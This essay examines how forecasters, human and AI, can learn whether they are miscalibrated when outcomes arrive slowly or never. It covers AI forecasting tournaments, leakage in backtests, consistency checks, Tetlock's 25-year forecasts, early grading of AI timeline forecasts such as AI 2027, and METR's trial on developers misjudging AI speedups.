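Training probably improved discrimination as well. If the gap were the same size in every band, miscalibration would account for about 0.047 of the untrained model's Brier score on the Metaculus questions and 0.011 of the trained model's. That drop of 0.036 is a little over half of the total improvement, which suggests that the model did more than make its probabilities less extreme. This is only a rough estimate, because the gaps surely weren't all the same size.

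Unlike the model, the people in Martin and Mandel's experiments didn't improve, even though they received their scores immediately. The model was scored on far more outcomes, and the program used every score to adjust it, while a person can read her score without changing how she forecasts.

One reason for caution is that Turtel and colleagues work at Lightning Rod Labs, which offers the platform that generated the data. They also discarded questions that Gemini couldn't settle, which made the outcomes clearer than those a forecaster would meet in practice. They trained the model only on past events, so they haven't tested whether it would keep learning from new ones.

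The method removes the wait only when questions settle quickly, because each event has to happen after the model's original training data end and before the new training begins. Turtel and colleagues used forecast dates covering seven months. To train a model on ten-year forecasts in the same way, they would need a model that had learned nothing from the last ten years of text, or a reliable way to stop it from using what it had learned.

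### When the answer leaks

A test on past events can fail because the model has access to the answer, a problem called information leakage. The outcome may be in the model's training data, even if its developers believe the data end before the event. Its search tool may find an old article that has since been updated, or a new one with the wrong date. Telling the model to ignore what it has learned doesn't reliably fix the problem. The choice of questions can also reveal answers, as Paleka and colleagues showed with long-range questions that had settled early.

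Leakage can hide miscalibration as well as inflate accuracy. Suppose a model gives each answer it picks a 90% chance of being right, but only 80% would be right without outside help. If its search tool reveals the answers to half the questions and the model still gives those answers 90%, it will be right every time on that half and 80% of the time on the rest. It is then right 90% of the time overall and appears perfectly calibrated. Its developers would discover the ten-point overconfidence only when they used it on events that hadn't happened yet.

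A leak does more damage if it is in the training questions, because the scores then reward the model for confidence that depends on having the answer. The model may keep that confidence when the answer is unavailable.

Asking about the future is the surest protection against contaminated tests. Metaculus (2026), which runs a set of live tournaments and leaderboards called FutureEval, argues that answers can't contaminate a test if they don't exist yet. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 tournament, in which 173 automated forecasters, or bots, competed on 297 scored questions. One question opened every two hours and closed after 90 minutes. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

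Live tournaments reintroduce the feedback delay. The spring questions opened between January and April 2026 and settled by the end of May, but Wilson's analysis appeared only in September. Bot makers could follow individual results before then, and they could change their bots during the season. But by the time the full comparison appeared, the systems it covered were several months old, in a field where developers release new models every few weeks.

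ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, adds a new system to its main leaderboard 50 days after submission. A preliminary leaderboard ranks the system after about ten days, but it uses only the questions that software generates from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics.

### Accuracy and calibration in the current results

The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters on the questions these tournaments ask. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December, reports that the ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. On each yes-or-no question, the bots' score against the professionals is

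100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are those given to the outcome that occurred. A score of −0.26 means that where the professionals gave the true outcome 70%, the bots typically gave it about 69.8%. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots' score was −20.03, which corresponds to about 57%.

The summer difference is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could be somewhat better than the other. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

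An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition open to people and bots, for the first time in September 2026. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, including the top one, from the company Cassi AI (p = 0.41). However, the institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

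Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes how much this comparison means. Good Judgment is the commercial successor to the research project and sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are still worth considering. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and are supposed to require human-like judgement, but Good Judgment points out that a sports database or climate record can settle some of them. It also notes that systems may copy the market's price. In an earlier test, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

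A system that copies well-calibrated market prices will look well calibrated too, but it may still be badly overconfident on questions that have no market. Those are presumably the questions people most want a forecaster for.

None of these headline results measures calibration separately. Two forecasters could each answer a long series of yes-or-no questions and both get a Brier score of 0.20, even though only one is well calibrated. The first sorts events into a group that happens 80% of the time and a group that happens 20% of the time, but gives probabilities of 100% and 0%. The second sorts events less well, into groups that happen 72% and 28% of the time, and gives those probabilities. The first is overconfident by 20 percentage points and the second is perfectly calibrated, so a bot that ties on total score could be like either one.

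Metaculus fitted a curve to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025 to adjust their stated probabilities to better match the outcomes. On yes-or-no questions, this improved the average Brier score by 0.016. Miscalibration adds the square of the gap between stated probability and observed frequency to the score, so the improvement corresponds to a typical gap of about 13 percentage points. Current bots are much more accurate and may well be better calibrated too, but *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, still lists overconfidence among the systems' flaws.

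Many bot makers set fixed limits on how high or low a probability can go, rather than wait for the model to become calibrated. In the autumn 2025 tournament, 38% of the prize-winning bots had such limits. They protect a bot from a very bad score when it misreads a question. Like the laboratory training that mainly lowered people's confidence, they don't help identify which confident forecasts are wrong.

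Good results on one kind of question may not carry over to another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) describes a test from about a year earlier in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. These questions also provide fewer outcomes, because a forecast can't be scored if its condition never occurs. The Good Judgment Project had to discard half of each conditional forecast for this reason.

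### Errors that show before the outcome

Some errors are visible before the outcome is known. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a bill will pass and a 55% chance that it won't, at least one of the two must be wrong, because they add up to 115%. If she bet at those odds, she would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the bill passes, and 55 cents for one worth a dollar if it fails. She would spend $1.15 and get back one dollar whether or not the bill passed.

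A forecaster who gives a bill a 60% chance of passing and a 55% chance of failing can improve her score without learning anything about the bill. If she subtracts 7.5 points from each forecast, they become 52.5% and 47.5%, which add up to 100%. Her total squared error then falls from 0.463 to 0.451 if the bill passes, and from 0.563 to 0.551 if it fails.

A consistency check looks for contradictions of this kind. There are many possible rules:

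| Rule | Forecasts that break it |
|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 60% that a bill passes, 55% that it fails |
| A later deadline can't make an event less likely | 30% by 2030, 25% by 2035 |
| The chance of A and B equals the chance of A times the chance of B given A | 50% that a treaty is signed, 80% that it is ratified if signed, 60% for both (should be 40%) |
| Today's forecast equals the average of the forecasts one expects to hold later | 30% today, with equal chances of 60% and 20% after next week's poll (should be 40%) |

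These checks suit AI forecasters well. A person who answers both questions about the bill in one sitting will probably notice the contradiction, but developers can put each question to a model in a separate session, so it can't adjust one answer to fit another. They can do this thousands of times in an afternoon.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), by Paleka and colleagues, found that models with more consistent forecasts also tended to have better Brier scores. Consistency is therefore a useful sign of forecast quality before outcomes are known. The correlation doesn't show that making a model more consistent will make it more accurate, because stronger models may be better at both.

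The checks also can't detect miscalibration that is consistent across all of a person's forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 90% chance and each of their opposites 10%. If only 60 of the events happen, she is overconfident by 30 points, yet every pair adds up to 100%. Likewise, someone who believes coups are twice as common as they are can make forecasts that all agree with one another. When a check does find a contradiction, it doesn't identify which forecast is wrong.

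Still, for a question that settles in 2050, a consistency check is one of the few tests available today.

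## Forecasts that take years or decades to settle

In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked people who study world politics how likely various events were over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. He later co-led the Good Judgment Project, whose questions usually settled within months. The last of the 25-year forecasts settled in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored them in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*.

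### Nuclear weapons and borders

The forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons and confirm it with a verifiable test. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. Tetlock chose subjects that change slowly to give forecasters a fair chance, and he left out obvious cases, such as whether Iceland would acquire nuclear weapons.

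Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock counted four of the 1988 group as specialists in nuclear weapons. In the 1997 group, he counted 11 as specialists in nuclear weapons and nine as specialists in borders. Participants spent about a minute on each country.

| Forecast | Share that happened | Average forecast minus that share | Brier score, specialists | Brier score, others | Brier score, base rate |
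|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | +2 points | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | +6 points | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | −3 points | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | −1 point | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | −3 points | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

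The last column shows the score a forecaster would have received by giving every question the same probability, equal to the share of events that eventually happened. Nobody could have known that share in advance.

Nuclear specialists did clearly better than the others. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the declarations that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while the others gave 52% and 13%. Border specialists had no such advantage. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the science behind building a bomb is much better understood than the causes of secession.

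They report calibration only for the three horizons combined. The typical gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened was about five points, and specialists and non-specialists hardly differed. This average is flattering because 65% of all the forecasts were zero and most of the events never happened. Zeros were common partly because the scale went up in steps of ten points, so people had to round very small chances down. The high forecasts were less reliable. When non-specialists thought a country more likely than not to declare nuclear weapons, they were wrong 45% of the time. The lowest such probability on the scale was 60%, so they should have been wrong at most 40% of the time.

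The nuclear forecasts also show that an error can appear only at longer horizons. After ten years, the average forecast matched the share of declarations, so anyone who checked the record in 2007 would have found no general bias, but the 25-year forecasts were six points too high.

Even so, the forecasters couldn't have learned much from these outcomes. Nearly 2,800 forecasts about nuclear weapons depended on tests by three countries: India, Pakistan and North Korea. If Iran had also declared itself a nuclear power in 2008, the 25-year share would have been 17% instead of 12%, and the overestimate would have shrunk to about one percentage point. The forecasters would have needed more countries and more time to find out whether they had misjudged the risk.

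Forecasters get even less feedback on nuclear war. In 1997 the specialists gave an average 11% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. But if the true risk had been 5% a year, the chance of no nuclear attack in those 25 years would still have been 28%.

Tetlock could have spotted one kind of error without waiting for outcomes, as with the consistency checks for AI forecasters. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance within five years and thinks the risk is constant, she should give it 36% within ten years and 67% within 25. Most people whose five-year forecast was at least 10% raised their forecasts for longer periods by too little, and the nuclear specialists came closest to getting this right. Raising them too little is only an error if the forecaster thought the risk was constant,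 and she might have had good reasons to expect it to fall.

### How experts explain a miss

Even when an outcome finally arrives and contradicts their forecast, experts don't always treat it as evidence against them. In *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief System Defenses* (1998), Tetlock found that experts on world politics readily accepted that history had nearly gone another way when this rescued one of their forecasts ("I was almost right"), but tended to reject such close calls when they threatened a theory the experts liked. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) describes other defences, such as saying that the forecast was just off on timing or that a shock from outside politics had upset a sound forecast.

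Some of these defences are reasonable. Quebec voted against independence in 1995 by about one percentage point, so someone who had given secession a 60% chance could fairly say that it nearly happened. But people whose forecasts come true rarely volunteer that they were almost wrong, and an honest accounting would apply the same rule to hits and misses. The 25-year study did something like this by recalculating the border scores as though Quebec, Scotland or Kurdistan had broken away, and the scores got slightly worse.

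A forecaster's claim that she was "just off on timing" can be tested. The claim is especially tempting for long-range forecasts, because she can always ask for a few more years. Suppose she gave each of many events a 90% chance of happening within ten years, with the same risk every year. That implies an annual risk of about 21%, so about half of the events that missed the deadline should happen within the next three years. If far fewer do, she was wrong about more than the timing.

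### Why most old forecasts teach so little

Tetlock's forecasts were at least precise enough to score. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser looked for other records of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. He did this for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how much to rely on such forecasts. He concluded that it was hard to learn much from the records he found.

Many long-range forecasts were too vague to check. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A computer had beaten the world chess champion by then but could do little else, so whether they were right depends on what they meant. A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is much easier to check, and it was about ten parts per million too high. But the forecasters hadn't said how sure they were, so we can't judge their calibration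 from the miss.

Muehlhauser also found few baselines for comparison, such as a continuation of the existing trend. Without one, it's hard to tell whether a good record required skill. Someone could make hundreds of correct forecasts by repeatedly predicting that the world's population would stay above five billion. Measuring calibration requires stated probabilities but not a baseline.

Delay causes only some of these problems. Over several decades, agencies stop collecting figures or change what they count. Muehlhauser describes a 1967 forecast of the number of Americans aged 14 and over. The two available sources disagreed, and one counted only people aged 15 and over. Delay probably also weakens the incentive to check forecasts. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent old studies had ever gone back to check them. But the forecasters of 1964 could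 have written down probabilities and defined their terms. Muehlhauser admits that this takes effort, and that most of Open Philanthropy's own forecasts about its grants are imprecise.

### Accuracy at different horizons

Tetlock claimed that experts' accuracy in forecasting politics "declined toward chance five years out". People sometimes overstate this as experts being unable to forecast more than five years ahead. Open Philanthropy found that the decline in his 2005 data was smaller than Tetlock's claim had led Muehlhauser to expect.

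Muehlhauser also describes an unpublished analysis of the Good Judgment Project. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly no better than chance at predicting which events would happen. Superforecasters did clearly better than chance, and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Just before closing, both groups almost always gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%.

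These figures measure discrimination, so they don't show that anyone was miscalibrated a year ahead. The comparison may also involve different questions at different horizons. Only questions open for at least 375 days could have a forecast that far before closing, and these might be harder or easier than the rest.

Asking the same questions at every horizon, as Tetlock did, removes some of this problem. But the questions can still change in difficulty, because more events have time to happen over 25 years than over five. The nuclear specialists' Brier score worsened from 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25, but relative to the base-rate forecaster they did worst at five years, when the two scores were about the same. Almost nothing happened in those five years, so there was little room to do better than the base rate. The specialists' score was a third of the base-rate forecaster's at ten years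 and half of it at 25. On borders, the forecasters' advantage over the base rate was smallest at 25 years.

A partial remedy is to compare a forecaster's actual score with her expected score, as *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* does. This accounts for questions she knows are hard. A large gap at long horizons would suggest that she doesn't realise how hard long-range questions are.

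### Grading AI 2027 early

People who forecast AI progress often want to know whether they are wrong before the main event is due. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, describes AI automating coding early in 2027 and becoming far more capable than people by the end of that year. According to AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview with one of the authors, this timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, so he thought the events had about an even chance of coming later. A delay therefore wouldn't by itself show that he was miscalibrated.

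In February 2026, the AI Futures Project published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each of 15 numerical predictions, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. They then grouped the predictions into categories and combined the categories to get an overall pace of about 65%.

The grouping matters because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. When Lifland and Kokotajlo counted every prediction equally, the average was 75% and the median 84%. They preferred to weight by category because they are mainly unsure how capable a given amount of computing power will make AI. That's sensible, but readers could trust the weighting more if the scenario had come with its own grading rules. The group later put the pace nearer 75%.

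This choice changes the implied dates. The scenario ends in December 2027, 32 months after its publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, it would take 49 months and end in May 2029. At 75%, it would take 43 months and end in November 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future. Allowing for this, they estimated in February that the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

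Some outcomes were clear. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's prediction of $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%.

Others depended on which forecast or estimate they used. METR, an organisation that tests AI capabilities, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they would take a skilled person. By this measure, progress was at 104% of the pace in the group's central model but only 66% of the pace on its original published graph, which contained an error.

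The group's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research had the opposite problem, because the starting point changed. According to a reply about the grading in Second Thoughts, the estimate scored 17% mostly because the group changed its mind about how large the speed-up was to begin with. The AI Futures Project had written the scenario before METR published a trial in which AI tools slowed developers down. After seeing the trial, it decided that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high. The speed-up in late 2025 then looked close to the original estimate for early 2025, so a real improvement during the year added almost nothing to the score.

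*AI 2027 Update* (2026), by the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes how Kokotajlo and Lifland's median dates for AI that can replace the best programmers moved later during 2025. In early 2026, both moved their dates earlier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for a similar milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In the project's next update, the dates moved slightly earlier again.

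Forecasters can reasonably go back and forth, because a forecaster who knew which way her next change would go should already have made it. But all of these changes were responses to early signs, so we can't use them to judge whether the medians for 2028 or 2029 are accurate.

### Other early grades

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred on most of its measures. Other groups underestimated progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risk, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and subject experts gave 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating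 progress.

The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed a third set of forecasts, in which 421 people made predictions for 2025. The website AI Digest had recruited them mostly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

| Quantity for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
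| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, advanced mathematics | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Five of the seven outcomes were above the median forecast. If outcomes were independent and equally likely to fall above or below the median, at least five would fall above it 23% of the time, so this is little evidence of a general bias. But the revenue forecast was off by a factor of two. Some of that error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey, though Epoch AI calculates that the forecasts would probably have been too low even with the right figure.

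Self-grading also makes a forecasting record harder to judge. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) lists two hits, five partials and three misses among its ten forecasts from 2025. The success rate is between 20% and 70%, depending on how one counts the partials. The publishers warn readers to be suspicious of the partials because the publishers do the grading themselves.

Early results also tend to expose the errors of people who expect slow progress first, because a forecast that AI won't do something by December can fail in March but can't be confirmed until December. A METR researcher wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that her January forecasts of AI's software skills for 2026 seemed much too conservative about a month later. She also thought that her forecast about AI getting a paper into a top mathematics journal had failed, but when she looked more closely for *Hurtling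 through 2026* (2026), she found that the outcome was ambiguous.

### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

In March 2025 the AI company Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It described this as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. That forecast would be hard for an outsider to score, so *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, tries to make it testable. Its author gave the forecast about a 6% chance of coming true.

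The post counts the forecast as clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI obviously can't do any of the following:

- carry out virtually all AI research and development without human help
- do virtually all the remote scientific research at most companies or laboratories in most relevant fields
- do the great majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely.

Anthropic stated the deadline more clearly than the probability. It wrote "we expect" in a blog post, but its formal submission said that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Redwood's author, who estimated 6%, assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. On that assumption, a missed deadline would be only about 1.9 times as likely under the 6% estimate as under Anthropic's (94% divided by 50%). If Anthropic meant 25%, the ratio falls to 1.25. The arrival of such systems by the deadline would be much more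 informative, because a 50% forecast gives that outcome about eight times the probability that Redwood's author did.

To get feedback sooner, the post works backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. It takes the pace of events in AI 2027 and compresses it to about 60% of the time:

| Date | Milestone |
|---|---|
| March 2026 | Research engineers work 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes a day's work |
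| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; AI usually completes two weeks' work |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; AI usually completes many months' work |
| December 2026 | AI can do virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | AI can do virtually all AI research and development |

The first milestone was close to correct. Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimated in the spring that engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic were working about 1.6 times as fast. In May, METR estimated that the task length at which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeds half the time was at least 16 hours. Redwood's author halves METR's figures to estimate performance on a company's own tasks, which gives at least eight hours, or a working day. He had expected AI to reach roughly this level in December 2026, so progress was well ahead of his forecast, though the halving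 is only a guess.

This falls far short of confirming Anthropic's forecast, because the later milestones require much faster progress. They are also harder to check, since METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. As of October 2026, the forecast remains open. Redwood set the milestones, so Anthropic could miss one even if everything it said was correct.

Anthropic has made few intermediate forecasts. In March 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Redwood Research judged that this hadn't happened on time, though the situation was complicated. Anthropic later reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. A six-month forecast that takes more than a year is a large miss for anyone planning around it, though Amodei might reasonably say he was only wrong about the timing.

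People also have to stand by a forecast to learn anything from its outcome. In a discussion of *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, one commenter guessed that the date was a slightly outdated company position that Anthropic would either update or quietly drop.

### Short-term questions in place of long-term ones

The Redwood milestones are an example of replacing a distant question with nearer ones that bear on it. This method works only if people who disagree about the distant event also disagree about the nearer ones. If a milestone is equally likely whether or not powerful AI is on its way, reaching it is not evidence either way.

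The link between the two questions also has to be right. Suppose a forecaster gives each of many distant events a 50% chance. For each, she picks an early sign that she thinks has an 80% chance of appearing if the event is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. She should then expect

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

so about half the signs should appear. If only 30% do, she has made a mistake somewhere. She might be badly overconfident about the distant events, which would have to have a 17% chance to produce this result. But the events might really have a 50% chance, with the signs appearing only 40% of the time when an event is coming. The early record fits both explanations equally well, and she can't tell them apart until some of the distant events settle.

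Forecasters disagree about how much benchmark scores reveal about progress towards transformative AI. Epoch AI points out that Ege Erdil, who expects transformative AI to take decades, doesn't necessarily expect scores to rise slowly. He considers them weaker evidence of progress towards it than Lifland does. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected them later. A year of outcomes therefore revealed some errors in forecasts for 2025 but did little to settle which group was right about 2030.

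Forecasters can make the method more useful by saying in advance how they will react. Redwood's author wrote that if engineers were working three times as fast in June 2026 and AI was usually completing tasks of several weeks, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 from 6% to perhaps 15%. That makes it harder for him to explain the result away afterwards. It also shows that he didn't think one milestone could prove much, since reaching it would less than triple the odds.

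### Scoring forecasters against one another

Ezra Karger and colleagues, including Tetlock, proposed reciprocal scoring in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) as a way to score forecasts without waiting for the outcome, for questions that nobody can settle in a useful time. They put skilled forecasters into two separate groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions score better, so if a forecaster thinks the other group will work hard to find the truth, her best strategy is to do the same.

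This scoring method provides the incentive that Muehlhauser found missing from old studies, and it can do so within days. Karger and colleagues found that on questions with known outcomes, people scored this way were about as accurate as people scored on the outcomes themselves. But the method can reveal that someone is miscalibrated about a distant event only if the other group's median is well calibrated. If both groups make the same mistake, everyone gets a good score, and a forecaster who notices the mistake has a reason to keep quiet about it. If she thinks the chance is 3% but expects the others to say 10%, she can expect a better score by saying 10%.

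The groups also have to reach their answers independently. If everyone has read the same well-known estimate, they may converge on it because they expect others to.

Tetlock's 25-year forecasts show how easily two groups can share an error. Nuclear specialists gave an average chance of 16% that a country would declare nuclear weapons, and non-specialists gave 17%, but the true share was 12%. Comparing their averages would have reassured both groups that their general level of concern was normal. In 1997, both groups also gave nearly identical probabilities of nuclear war within 50 years (29% and 30%) and within 100 years (40% and 42%), and those forecasts don't fall due until 2047 and 2097.

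## Software developers judging how much AI speeds them up

In early 2025, a group of experienced programmers thought AI was saving them time when it was probably slowing them down. A programmer who uses AI to fix a bug usually knows within hours how long the job took, so their mistake suggests that knowing outcomes promptly isn't enough for programmers to judge how much time AI saves them.

The evidence comes from a randomised trial by METR, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). The sixteen developers in the trial had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly chose which tasks the developer could use AI for.

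The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They recorded their screens and reported how long they spent. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. METR also described the study to outside experts and paid them for accurate predictions of the result.

| Estimate | Effect of AI on time taken |
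|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

In a later update, METR (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval for the measured effect as 2% to 39% more time with AI. The developers believed that AI cut a one-hour job to 48 minutes, but with AI it took about 71 minutes on average. The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, which are now long out of date.

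### The comparison nobody sees

A developer who finishes a task with AI in 100 minutes knows her time immediately, but not how long the task would have taken without AI. It would have taken 125 minutes if AI cut her time by 20%, or 84 minutes if AI increased it by 19%. She can't find out which by redoing the task without AI, because she now knows the solution. Getting feedback sooner therefore wouldn't help her judge how AI affected her speed.

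She could compare the tasks she did with AI to those she did by hand, but she probably chose AI for particular kinds of work. Suppose routine tasks take her 60 minutes by hand and hard ones 180, she has equal numbers of each, and AI makes every task take 20% longer. What she sees depends on how she decides when to use it:

| When she uses AI | Average with AI | Average by hand | Apparent effect of AI |
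|---|---|---|---|
| Only on routine tasks | 72 minutes | 180 minutes | 60% less time |
| Only on hard tasks | 216 minutes | 60 minutes | 260% more time |
| When a coin lands heads | 144 minutes | 120 minutes | 20% more time |

Over many tasks, the coin gives her about the same mix of routine and hard work in both groups, so the remaining difference is due to AI. She still doesn't know how long any particular task would have taken by hand, but the comparison is fair on average.

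Chance can still make one group slightly harder. In METR's trial, the developers had expected the tasks in the AI group to take 116 minutes by hand, compared with 106 for the others. The AI group's average time was 34% longer, but part of that difference came from the harder tasks. Becker and colleagues corrected for this by fitting the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + error

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is her forecast of the time without AI. In effect, β compares tasks that she expected to be equally long. The estimated slowdown, e^β − 1, is 19%.

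A developer who flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI on each task would need about 60 tasks to tell a 19% slowdown from a 20% saving, using the same error rates as for the 90% forecaster earlier. This assumes her tasks vary as much as those in METR's study, where, judging from the width of METR's interval, the time a task took typically differed from the equation's prediction by a factor of nearly two. The participants completed about 15 tasks each, so most of them couldn't have discovered the mistake alone, even if they had carefully recorded their own times.

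### Wrong estimates and miscalibration

Like the students who predicted their exam marks, the developers gave single estimates without probabilities, so the trial can't show whether they were overconfident. METR estimates that AI slowed about three quarters of them, though the estimates for individual developers are rough because each did so few tasks. If all 16 had been 90% sure that AI had saved them time, they would have been badly overconfident.

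The developers' estimates were biased in one direction. We can't treat this as 16 independent mistakes, because the developers all used similar AI tools in the same few months and may have heard the same enthusiastic claims about them.

The developers were much better at predicting which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts of how long each task would take correlated with the actual times at 0.64 when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't. They also had some idea of where AI would help. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they forecast the largest time savings, about a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the forecast savings got smaller.

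This resembles good discrimination with a large general bias, and the kind of feedback the developers got may explain it. Developers can see when an AI suggestion fails, and these developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Seeing those failures could teach them which tasks suit AI without showing them whether it saves time overall.

### Objections to the trial

The study had only sixteen developers, and its published interval for the slowdown starts just two points above zero. The interval became somewhat wider when Becker and colleagues also allowed for chance in which developers took part, so it is not quite certain that AI slowed developers like these. The evidence that they misjudged its effect is stronger, because even a 2% slowdown is 22 points away from the 20% saving they estimated.

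The developers also timed themselves, so they might have counted their hours differently when they used AI. METR checked this against the screen recordings. On the tasks with recordings, AI added 25% to the recorded time and 24% to the time the developers reported.

In a blog post named after the paper, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, the programmer Simon Willison argues that the trial mainly measured developers who were still learning to use AI tools. More than half had never used Cursor, and the one developer with over 50 hours of Cursor experience saved time. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the paper, replied that earlier studies had found savings among people with no more experience. Over 90% of METR's developers had already used AI chatbots, which most outside reviewers had considered the important skill before the result was known.

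The data give Willison's theory little support. The slowdown was similar after METR excluded up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI. After publication, a second developer, whom AI had slowed down, told METR that he had in fact used Cursor for more than 100 hours. Counting him among the experienced users reduces that group's time saving from about 25% to roughly zero. Rush accepts that some skills may take hundreds of hours to learn. He also points out that heavy users may get worse at programming without AI, which would make AI look more useful even if it hadn't improved.

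Another objection is that developers may have done more on each task when they had AI. They wrote 47% more code with AI per hour of forecast work, although chance could explain the difference and longer code isn't necessarily better. Developers who said AI led them to expand their tasks had a smaller slowdown than the rest, which counts against this explanation. Becker and colleagues treat the effect of expanded tasks as unclear.

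The researchers also warn against applying the result to other kinds of programming. The developers in the study knew their code extremely well, and much of what they knew was not written down anywhere the AI could read it. On a new or unfamiliar project, the same tools could have saved a lot of time.

### Why AI may feel faster

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found a similar error on much simpler tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming an Olympic medallist. People expected AI to save 56 seconds per task on average, but it saved about eight, which could be due to chance. On the easier tasks, AI slowed people down by ten seconds. Predictions of how long the tasks would take without AI were accurate. Different people made the predictions and did the tasks, so the study measures the error in the average prediction but not how wrong each person was.

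In another experiment, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks either with AI or alone. Those who had used AI then agreed more strongly that it was faster, and chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone. Their beliefs became less accurate even though they had just experienced how long the tasks took with AI.

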